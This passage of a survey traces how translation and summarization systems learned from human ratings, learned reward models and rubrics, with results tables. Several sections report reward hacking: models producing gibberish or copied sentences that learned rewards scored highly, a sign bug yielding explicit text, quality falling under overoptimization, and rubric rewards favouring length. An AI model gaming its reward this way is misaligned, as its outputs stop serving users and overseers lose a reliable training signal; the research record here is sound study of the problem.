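Learning from human ratings uses the same formula as learning from a BLEU reward, but the lack of a reference translation rules out most of the refinements that researchers had added. A program with a reference can score 100 candidates for minimum risk training, or the greedy output for self-critical training, while a user scores only the translation on the screen. Bahdanau and colleagues had trained a critic that took the reference as input and learned from the scores of partial translations. Nguyen and colleagues tried that method without the reference or the partial scores and got no reasonable results.

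The first experiments did not involve any people. A program compared each translation with a hidden reference and passed on only the score. Kreutzer and colleagues started with a French–English system trained on debates in the European Parliament and adapted it to news commentary and to TED talks, using GLEU as the score:

| Feedback | BLEU on news commentary | BLEU on TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.20 | 24.35 |
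| Preferences between two translations | 28.99 | 24.59 |
| Scores, no baseline | 30.09 | 28.54 |
| Scores minus their running average | 31.28 | 30.24 |

Further training on the news references reached 33.31, so training on the scores alone achieved two thirds of that gain. It also lowered BLEU on parliamentary debates, the system's original domain, by only about 2 points, compared with nearly 5 after training on the references. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (2016) had reported a gain of only about 1.3 points for a phrase-based system adapted from parliamentary debates to news.

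To create each pair for a preference, the system sampled one translation normally and another with one word drawn from a reversed distribution, in which improbable words became probable. Sokolov and colleagues had gotten their best results from this kind of preference with simpler models, but here preferences worked less well than scores.

The best news system trained on about 755,000 scored translations of 40,000 sentences, or about 19 per sentence. Real users would be unlikely to score that many. The researchers also used reference translations of other news sentences to decide when to stop training, which a service without references could not do.

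### Simulated ratings with human faults

Unlike a program that computes GLEU, people do not always give the same translation the same score. Nguyen and colleagues therefore distorted the scores in three ways before passing them on. They treated a smoothed sentence-level BLEU score $s$ as the rating an expert would give.

**Coarse ratings.** Star ratings have only a few levels, so the program rounds $s$ to $\text{round}(gs)/g$, which leaves $g + 1$ possible values.

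**Noisy ratings.** Different people rate the same translation differently. To find out how much, the researchers used crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. Ratings varied most for mediocre translations. The program adds random noise with a variance of $\lambda\, \sigma(s)^2$, where

$$\sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64\,s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50 \\ 67 - 0.67\,s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

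and $\lambda = 1$ matches the crowdworkers. A translation that deserves a 50 then gets ratings with a standard deviation of about 33 points.

**Skewed ratings.** Some raters are harsh and others generous. The program replaces each score $s$ with $s^\rho$. When $\rho = 4$, a score of 0.3 becomes 0.008.

Without distortion, one pass through about 165,000 sentences raised the average sentence-level BLEU by 2.8 points for German–English and 1.1 for Chinese–English. The distortions affected these gains as follows:

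| Distortion | Little or no loss | Worse cases |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | six or more levels | with only 0 and 1, a gain of at least one point remains |
| Noisy | up to about 20% of human variance | at full human variance, the gain shrinks by about 30% |
| Skewed | at least 90% of the gain remains for most values of $\rho$ | at $\rho = 4$, the gain shrinks by up to 35% |

There is a simple reason why noise did so little harm. If the error $\epsilon$ averages zero for every translation, then

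$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) + \epsilon)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

so the noise makes individual updates less accurate but leaves their average direction unchanged. More ratings can make up for it. They cannot make up for raters who consistently reward something other than a good translation, and the simulation did not include such raters. It was also easy in another respect, because the system had already seen over 95 percent of the sentences, with references, in its earlier training.

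### The shared task of 2017

Amazon and Heidelberg University set up a public test, which Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation*. Teams trained German–English systems mostly on news and political texts, then translated about 1.3 million lines of Amazon product descriptions. A server sent one line at a time and returned the smoothed BLEU score of each translation.

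The hidden references were edited machine translations and were often quite free. For "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden" ("burn time: at least 40 hours"), the reference was "40 hour minimum burn time". About half of the pairs were originally English-to-German translations, which the organizers reversed to make the feedback noisier.

The main result was the total score over all lines. Dividing it by the number of lines gives these averages on a scale from 0 to 100:

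| System | Learned from the scores | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the German text | no | 5.0 |
| Phrase-based | no | 17.7 |
| Best phrase-based learner | yes | 17.4 |
| Neural | no | 17.1 |
| Neural learner, no baseline | yes | 18.3 |
| Neural learner with a running average | yes | 16.4 |
| University of Maryland | no | 19.1 |
| Neural, trained on the references | no | 60.1 |

The Maryland team's winning system hardly used the feedback. The team retrained it on the available training sentences that most resembled the German product descriptions. According to *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (2017), the team also built reinforcement learning systems, one of which came close to the winner by the end.

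The total score puts learners at a disadvantage because they must try uncertain translations, and every bad one counts. Even so, the neural learner without a baseline beat the same system without learning by 7 percent. The running average had helped in the earlier experiments but lowered the score here. The 60.1 in the last row overstates what learning could have achieved, because that system had trained on the references it was scored against.

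### Learning from what a service has already shown

A company that runs a commercial translation service would not let its system learn in this way. The company wants to test every update before users see it, and it always shows the most probable translation, because trying others would mean showing users worse ones. It does have a log of past sentences $x_t$, the translations $y_t$ it showed, and their scores $r_t$.

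If the old system had sampled its translations, there would be a standard correction, which divides each translation's new probability by its old one. A system that always shows its first choice gives that choice an old probability of 1, so the correction does nothing. What remains is to maximize

$$V = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\, p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)$$

Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that this objective has a useless optimum. Scores are not negative, so $V$ is highest when every logged translation has a probability of 1, including the bad ones. Dividing by the sum of the probabilities makes the translations compete:

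$$V' = \frac{\sum_t r_t\, p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}{\sum_t p_\theta(y_t \mid x_t)}$$

This has a different useless optimum. Suppose the log contains three translations of different sentences, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2:

| New probabilities | $V$ | $V'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.003 | 0.90 |

The last row has the highest $V'$, even though it drops a good translation with a score of 0.8 and leaves the best one with very little probability. Nothing controls which translations receive the freed probability, and they may be worse than the old ones.

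The remedy is to train a second model, $\hat r$, that predicts scores from the log and can then score translations that nobody has seen. With $\bar p_t$ for a logged translation's probability divided by the average over the log, the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_t \Big[ \big(r_t - \hat r(x_t, y_t)\big)\, \bar p_t + \sum_y \hat r(x_t, y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x_t) \Big]$$

The second term favours any translation with a high predicted score, and the first corrects the prediction where a real score exists.

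In *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) tested these objectives on a phrase-based German–English system with simulated scores. BLEU on TED talks started at 22.8. It rose by 0.7 points with $V'$, by 1.4 with the predicted scores, and by 2.0 when they also tuned the weight given to the predictions. Tuning on reference translations raised it by 2.8. When the old system sampled its translations instead of always showing its first choice, the best gain was almost the same, at 2.1. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that the variety of the sentences made up for the lack of sampling, since the same word or phrase is translated differently in different contexts.

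### Star ratings and searches at eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to apply such methods to feedback from real users. eBay translated product titles from English into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the mouse over a title saw the original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. The log contained 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles, and half of the titles averaged five stars.

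Three bilingual experts also rated 1,000 of the titles. Their ratings had almost no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05), and the experts hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One title, for bean seeds, got one star from shoppers and 4.7 from the experts. Three other experts looked at 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with 42 percent, mostly the high ones. The shoppers had no instructions, and they may have been rating the product, its picture or their experience with eBay.

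Training on the ratings achieved nothing:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 |
| Star ratings, reweighted as in $V'$ | 28.19 |
| The same ratings in random order | 28.19 |
| Star ratings with predicted scores | 28.41 |
| All logged translations used as references | 34.47 |
| Only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

The second and third rows are close to the constant-reward control that Choshen and colleagues later ran, and here the information in the reward made no difference. The method itself could work, since the reweighted objective reached 30.19 with simulated BLEU scores on product titles but only 28.20 with those scores shuffled.

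The methods in the last three rows either don't use the ratings or use them only to select translations. The starting system had not been trained on product titles, so it gained six points from imitating title translations from eBay's own system. Choosing five-star titles was not significantly better than choosing titles at random.

Using a log probably made the ratings even less useful. If shoppers give more stars to titles of products they like, the extra stars depend on the product, not the translation. If a system sampled several translations per title, the extra stars would cancel out on average, as they would with a baseline. A log with only one translation per title doesn't allow this comparison, so training reinforces whatever translation the popular product happened to have.

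Training with the model that predicted star ratings raised the predicted rating by 1.5 points on a scale of 100 but did not improve BLEU, because the model greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

Searches gave a better signal. When a shopper typed a Spanish query, eBay translated it into English, searched for matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues collected about 164,000 cases in which the shopper had clicked on a title, and rewarded each word of a new translation that also occurred in the query. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and saw a title that translated "lock" as "cerradura". A new translation that used "candado" instead would be rewarded for that word because it was in the query.

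| System | BLEU | Share of query words in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 28.38 | 46.0% |
| Logged translations used as references | 34.39 | 63.2% |
| The same log with the query reward | 34.52 | 68.1% |

Nearly all of the gain in BLEU again came from imitating the log. The query reward added 0.13 points and produced a clearer gain in query words, which it measured directly. The researchers had to mix in maximum-likelihood training because the system would otherwise have learned to write only query words. The system still made mistakes, such as translating make-up foundation as "fundación", the word for a charitable foundation.

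Search queries have several advantages over star ratings as feedback. Shoppers choose their search words carefully because they want to find something. The reward applies to individual words, which avoids much of the credit assignment problem. Because the query works like a small piece of a reference translation written by the user, it can also score any translation, not only the one shown.

### How reliably people rate translations

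The failure at eBay left open whether ratings would work if researchers collected them more carefully. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations from different systems. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one by one on a five-point scale. Another 14 students saw the translations in pairs and chose the better one or "no preference". Neither group saw a reference translation, and both saw a quarter of the items twice to test whether each rater was consistent.

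The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

| | Five-point ratings | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After standardizing each rater's scores | 0.28 | – |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most consistent raters | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |

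The students found comparing translations slightly easier than scoring them, as many researchers assume. But they did not agree with each other more often when comparing, and the difference in self-agreement was not statistically significant. Unlike preferences, scores can be standardized to correct for harsh and generous raters, and they can show whether two similar translations are both good or both bad.

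Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the judgments, so that it could score unlimited new translations. For the five-point ratings, the network learned to predict the average standardized score. For the preferences, it learned a score $\hat r$ for each translation such that

$$P(y^1 \text{ preferred to } y^2) = \frac{e^{\hat r(y^1)}}{e^{\hat r(y^1)} + e^{\hat r(y^2)}}$$

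One network learned from ratings, and the other learned from pairwise preferences with the Bradley–Terry model. Neither predicted translation quality well. On new translations, the rank correlation between the network's scores and TER was −0.22 for the ratings network and −0.13 for the preference network, where −1 would be ideal because TER counts errors. The ratings network may have had an advantage, since 800 translations make 800 rated examples but only 400 pairs.

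| Reward for the translation system | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| The 800 human ratings, used directly | 27.5 |
| Network trained on human preferences | 27.8 |
| Network trained on human ratings | 28.1 |
| Network trained on simulated ratings | 28.2 |
| Unlimited simulated scores, used directly | 32.5 |

The 800 human-rated translations were only part of the training data behind the 1.1-point gain. To prevent overfitting, 80 percent of the training batches came from a set of 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores. The study did not test a network trained on that set alone, so it is unclear how much the human ratings contributed. Simulated ratings produced a nearly equal result, which would be consistent with a small contribution. The gains were measured only with BLEU and two other automatic metrics, not by human raters.

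### After 2018

The reliability study used the main parts of RLHF: human judgments, a network that learns to predict them, and reinforcement learning on the network's scores. The Bradley–Terry reward came from work on human preferences by Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017), which also led to RLHF for language models, so the two lines of research developed in parallel. The translation researchers added a close examination of the judgments. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020), a review of their work, objected that studies of preferences for summaries and language models had not evaluated how reliable those preferences were.

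The translation studies also provided early evidence of the weakness of learned rewards. At eBay, the predicted rating rose but the translations did not improve. In the reliability study, the researchers sampled at a low temperature to keep the system from writing sentences unlike those the network had been trained to rate. The KL penalty in RLHF serves a similar purpose.

Some recent work on deployed systems uses corrections instead of ratings. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) studies how to train language models on logs of users' edits to a model's text. It assumes these edits are reasonably good because users have a stake in solving their own problem, as eBay's shoppers had in their searches. Its experiments use simulated users. In translation, *Solving the Unsolvable* (2025) describes a project on Hong Kong court judgments that switched to large language models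 partly because the earlier translation service could not learn from translators' corrections. A corrected translation takes more work than a star rating, but it shows where the mistake was and can serve as a reference.

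## Replacing ROUGE with a reward learned from human judgments

By 2018, translation researchers had trained a network to predict people's ratings and used its predictions as a reward, but they evaluated the resulting translations only with automatic metrics. Over the next two years, three studies tried the same idea on summarization and asked people to judge the summaries.

### A reward from 2,500 rated summaries

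In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues first checked whether ROUGE can pick out good summaries. They used existing ratings of five summaries for each of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. The five were the reference, two from Abigail See's systems, and two from Paulus and colleagues' systems. Five crowdworkers had rated each summary's overall quality from −1 to 1.

The rank correlation between ROUGE scores and average human ratings was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L. Böhm and colleagues counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Only 39 percent of the summaries scored as good by ROUGE-1 met this standard. Like BLEU, ROUGE is more reliable for ranking whole systems than for judging individual summaries.

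They then trained a reward model on the same ratings. BERT converts the article and the summary into vectors, and a small network on top outputs a score, so the model needs no reference summary. The network learned to predict which of two summaries of the same article had the higher rating. On held-out summaries, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, and 56 percent of the summaries it identified as good were good according to the ratings.

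To test the reward in training, Böhm and colleagues took Chen and Bansal's system, which selects sentences with reinforcement learning and rewrites them with a fixed network, and replaced its ROUGE reward. Each added sentence now earned the amount by which it raised the predicted score. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3:

| Reward | ROUGE-1 | Average rating | Articles on which it was rated higher |
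|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 40.9 | 1.75 | 15% |
| Learned | 39.2 | 2.20 | 75% |

The difference in ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.0057) despite the small sample. Six of the ROUGE-trained system's summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the new system, which was trained on the learned reward. Böhm and colleagues made only the new system stop at 1.2 times the length of the reference, about as long as the ROUGE-trained system's summaries. This kept length from favouring either system, but it leaves open whether the learned reward could have taught the system when to stop.

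A second experiment used a system that only extracts sentences. It averaged 2.52 on 30 articles, against 2.27 for Refresh, an extractive system trained on ROUGE. The two systems differ in more than the reward, and the new one also received a bonus for choosing any of an article's first three sentences.

### Choosing the best of four texts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a much larger model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters that could already write fluent English. Paid labelers read an input with four possible outputs and picked the best. The team had first tried ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently and their scores drifted as the model's text changed.

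If the labeler picks output $y_b$ for input $x$, the reward model $r$ minimizes

$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. Suppose the model scores one of four outputs 1 and the other three 0. The output scored 1 has a probability of 0.48, and the others have 0.17 each. The loss is 0.74 if the labeler picks the output scored 1. If the labeler picks another, the loss is 1.74, and training raises the chosen output's score relative to the rest.

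Ziegler and colleagues then trained the language model with PPO, computing the reward by subtracting the KL penalty that Jaques and colleagues had used for music and chatbots from the learned score. To test the penalty's effect, they removed it in an experiment that used a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews as the reward. The model produced gibberish such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier scored as 99.97 percent likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for varied output did not help.

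With the penalty, 5,000 comparisons were enough to teach the model to continue book excerpts in a happy tone. Labelers preferred its continuations to the starting model's 88 percent of the time, and to those of a model trained on the review classifier 77 percent of the time.

### Summaries made of copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues used up to 60,000 comparisons for each of two summarization datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and Reddit posts. As training changes a model, its text becomes less like the text the reward model learned from, so the team collected comparisons online. Labelers kept judging the current model's summaries during training, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times. Labelers preferred the resulting model's summaries to those of a model trained only on comparisons of the starting model's text, by 64 to 36 percent on Reddit and 65 to 35 percent on CNN/Daily Mail. For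 the style tasks, online collection made no difference.

| Summaries compared with the human-feedback model's | Human-feedback model wins, Reddit | Human-feedback model wins, news |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on references | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The second row looks too good, and the third row helps explain why. The model had learned to copy whole sentences from the text, which it did 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent of the time on news, though it skipped greetings and other openings that carried no information.

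The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model and found that the copying model had 26 and 29 accurate summaries, while the model trained on references had 8 and 19. Labelers may also have looked for copied sentences because that is a quick way to check accuracy. The researchers agreed with each other on the best of four texts about 60 percent of the time, but with the labelers less than half the time.

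The reward model had thus learned a standard that the researchers did not share. Their main evaluation could not detect this because it used the same pool of labelers. ROUGE did not resolve the disagreement either. A model trained on reference summaries and then on human feedback had the best ROUGE scores and copied whole sentences much less often, 6 percent of the time on Reddit and 30 percent on news. But its paraphrases were often wrong, and labelers preferred the copying model's summaries in 80 percent of cases on Reddit and 74 percent on news.

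In the happy-text task, a programming error flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have led to incoherent text, but the error also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps text fluent whether the reward is right or wrong, so the model was trained toward the worst scores while staying close to natural English. Labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

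### Closer supervision of the labelers

Much of the same team tried again in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a one- or two-sentence summary. They kept only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that length would affect the comparisons less.

OpenAI also changed how it worked with labelers. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, not by the number of summaries. New labelers practised on examples that researchers had already judged. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before seeing the post or comparing two summaries of it, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. Labelers now agreed with researchers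 on 77 percent of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent). OpenAI gathered comparisons in large batches because it had found quality hard to monitor when collecting them online, during training.

Each comparison involved two summaries, which simplifies the loss to

$$L(r) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

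where $y^+$ is the summary the labeler preferred. This is the Bradley–Terry model that Kreutzer and colleagues had fitted to 400 pairs of translations, now with about 64,800 comparisons. A lead of one point means a predicted 73 percent chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88 percent.

Stiennon and colleagues trained language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, first on the reference summaries and then with PPO and a KL penalty. Labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a model ten times as large trained only on the references. For the larger PPO-trained model, the figure was about 70 percent, or 65 percent after a statistical correction for length, since labelers liked longer summaries and the model had learned to write close to the length limit.

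The models also worked on news articles, although their human feedback had come entirely from Reddit summaries. Labelers rated overall quality from 1 to 7:

| News summaries | Average length in characters | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, Reddit references | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, Reddit human feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, news references | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
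| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The human-feedback model nearly matched the model trained on news, with summaries a little over half as long. The last two rows are relevant to ROUGE because a ROUGE reward on CNN/Daily Mail trains a system to match the reference summaries. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases where labelers had rated an article's first three sentences at least three points above the reference. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that was not in the article. The references are highlights that news sites often write for readers who have already seen the headline.

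### Agreement with labelers

Stiennon and colleagues then compared ROUGE with the reward model. They first measured how often each one ranked two summaries generated by the same model in the same order as a labeler did. Random guessing would match the labeler's ranking 50 percent of the time.

| Summaries compared | Another labeler | 6.7B reward model | ROUGE | Longer summary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
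| Reddit, 1.3B model trained on references | 68.6% | 70.8% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| Reddit, 6.7B model trained on references | 70.8% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, 6.7B model trained on human feedback | 60.4% | 62.3% | 49.9% | 55.8% |
| News, 6.7B model trained on news references | 66.9% | 66.5% | 55.2% | 62.4% |

The reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler did. ROUGE was only slightly better than chance on summaries from the weaker models and no better than chance on those from the best one. Labelers also agreed with each other less often on the best model's summaries, probably because few of them had obvious faults. On news articles, choosing the longer summary predicted labelers' choices better than ROUGE did.

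The reward model was trained on these labelers' judgments, so some of its agreement with them could reflect their habits. But on a smaller set of comparisons that the researchers judged themselves, it matched their choices 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 59.1 percent for ROUGE.

The reward model also detected errors that word counts miss. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the people's roles in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher in 97 percent of cases. But it favoured length more than people did, and it scored a post's title above the same title written twice only 58 percent of the time. The smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end, even when the post told a story rather than asking for advice.

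### Quality under harder optimization

The second test measured how summary quality changes with stronger optimization for each score. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-$N$ sampling, which means they generated $N$ summaries with the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on reference summaries and kept the one with the highest score. They varied $N$ up to 2,048 and had labelers compare the chosen summaries with the references.

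**One sample.** With $N = 1$ there is nothing to choose between, so ROUGE and the reward models all start at the same quality.

**The first gains.** Any score that agrees with people more often than chance helps to discard poor summaries. If score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the expected gain in standard deviations of quality is

$$\text{gain} = \rho\, m_N$$

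where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, 1.42 for 8 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. Böhm and colleagues' linear correlations were 0.304 for ROUGE-1 and 0.531 for their learned reward. With these, choosing among 8 summaries would add 0.43 or 0.76 standard deviations, and choosing among 1,000 would add 0.99 or 1.72.

Summary quality peaked at a smaller $N$ with ROUGE than with the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower. ROUGE also has a built-in limit in this test, because a summary identical to the reference gets a perfect score but can only tie with the reference.

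Quality fell much faster under ROUGE than under the reward models. Under the formula above, it would never fall, however weak the correlation. Since it did, the highest-scoring summaries must be unusual ones for which the correlation no longer holds. For ROUGE, these could be summaries that happen to share many words with the reference but miss its point.

The learned reward also failed when Stiennon and colleagues optimized against it too strongly. They used PPO to train several models on an earlier reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Summary quality rose at first, then fell while the predicted score kept rising. OpenAI reported that the best summaries had about the same predicted score as the top 1 percent of references, so quality began to fall roughly where few human-written summaries scored higher.

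The most heavily optimized model summarized a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics. Its summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends by asking for help changing a "policy". It wrote about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent in nearly the same words. The summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about, but few people would want to read them.

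### Which comparisons isolate the reward

The human-feedback models of 2020 differed from the ROUGE-trained summarizers of 2017 in their reward, starting model, KL penalty and quality of human data. Comparing them therefore cannot show how much the reward mattered.

The best-of-$N$ test is the cleanest comparison of rewards because it changes only the score, keeping the model and selection method fixed. It gives ROUGE an advantage, since ROUGE uses the reference summary for each post, while the reward model has only the post. Böhm and colleagues' swap of rewards inside Chen and Bansal's system supports the same conclusion, though with fewer ratings and the added length rule. But the best-of-$N$ test involves no training, and in Chen and Bansal's system the reward affects only which sentences the system picks. None of the three studies trained a large pretrained model on ROUGE with a KL penalty,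 so they do not show how readable such a model's summaries would have been.

The 61 versus 43 percent result reflects the whole procedure, including thousands of hours of labeling. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have people spend the same time writing better references, so it is unknown whether ordinary training on such references would have done as well.

Pretraining helped the reward model as well as the text generator. Böhm and colleagues trained reward models on the same ratings without BERT. The closest equivalent to the BERT model, a network that used only pretrained word vectors, reached a rank correlation of 0.32, hardly better than ROUGE-1's 0.29. The best model without BERT reached 0.40, and the best with it reached 0.51. Human ratings of 2,500 examples were therefore not enough on their own to produce a much better reward.

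Ziegler and colleagues' model produced gibberish when trained without a KL penalty, which shows how much the penalty matters even with a learned reward. Without it, the language can degrade as badly as it did when Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE alone. They got readable summaries by using a mixed loss, which also restrained the model. Comparing a ROUGE-trained model without such a restraint to a human-feedback model with one would therefore exaggerate the benefit of the learned reward.

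The effect of better labeling is harder to isolate. The 2020 models did not simply copy. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model's Reddit summaries, 46 percent of the word pairs appeared in the same order in the post, slightly less than for the same model trained only on references. But the 2020 models were also larger than the 2019 model and had learned from references before any human feedback. In 2019, adding training on references alone had coincided with a drop in whole-sentence copying on Reddit from 71 to 6 percent.

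### Overoptimization since 2020

Human ratings are too expensive for mapping the whole curve in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a large reward model play the part of the labelers. It judged pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from its choices, and the language model trained on one of the smaller ones. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the large model's score followed

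$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss. Under best-of-$N$, the score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so quality peaked higher and at a greater distance. More comparisons also helped. In these experiments, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It limited how far the model moved but did not improve the text at a given distance.

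The problem remains unsolved. Direct methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the problem across RLHF, direct methods and best-of-$N$ selection. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

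Much of the recent work tries to keep the reward model accurate as the language model changes, which was also the purpose of Ziegler and colleagues' online labeling. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) repeatedly adjusts the reward model to the language model's current outputs without new labels, and reaches a higher final reward than standard PPO. It is still unclear how much human data a given amount of optimization requires. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. Some newer reward models write out a verdict instead of producing a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) evaluates them by the language models they train, because accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons does not measure how well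 they work in training.

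## What recurred when rubrics and rules became rewards for language models

Researchers training large language models have again started to use rewards written in advance. These are mostly lists of criteria, not formulas for word overlap, and a second language model often does the grading. The trained models seldom write gibberish, but several problems seen in training on ROUGE and CIDEr have returned in other forms.

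### Rubrics, checklists and constraint checks

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. For each question, a stronger language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one Essential (weight 1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) or Pitfall (0.9, for mistakes to avoid). During training, GPT-4o-mini decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was

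$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. In a variant that worked slightly better, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) graded answers with yes/no questions based on the user's instruction. A language model wrote the questions by looking at answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. A grader then scored each new answer from 0 to 100 on every question, 25 times, and averaged the scores. If a program could check the answer to a question, such as whether a text contains three commas, the program's result counted for half of the score on that question. The total scores determined which of two answers was better, and the researchers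 trained a model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used only programs to check outputs. Their prompts included constraints, such as a minimum length or a word that must appear five times, and a short Python function checked each constraint.

A rubric based on a reference answer works much like ROUGE recall, but it measures how many of the reference's points an answer covers instead of how many of its n-grams. Under a ROUGE F-score, added text raises the score only if enough of it matches the reference. A rubric that only lists things to include favors longer answers, because extra text cannot lower the score and might meet another criterion.

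Pitfalls bring back a threshold that extra text must clear to raise the expected score, but the threshold is low. Suppose an extra passage has a 30 percent chance of meeting an Important criterion and a 20 percent chance of triggering a Pitfall. With Gunjal's weights, the expected change in the numerator is $0.7 \times 0.3 - 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.03$, so the passage still raises the score on average.

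### Acknowledged ancestors

This resemblance does not mean that rubrics descend from text metrics. Gunjal and colleagues present them as an extension of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, the answer to a mathematics problem. In their formula, such a check is a rubric with one criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method of guiding training with a fixed list of written principles. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes research on reward models and on learned text metrics as running in parallel.

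Chang and colleagues, who trained on BLEU in 2025, cite MIXER and minimum risk training as precursors and set out to revisit them with modern models.

### Ranking answers and training on them

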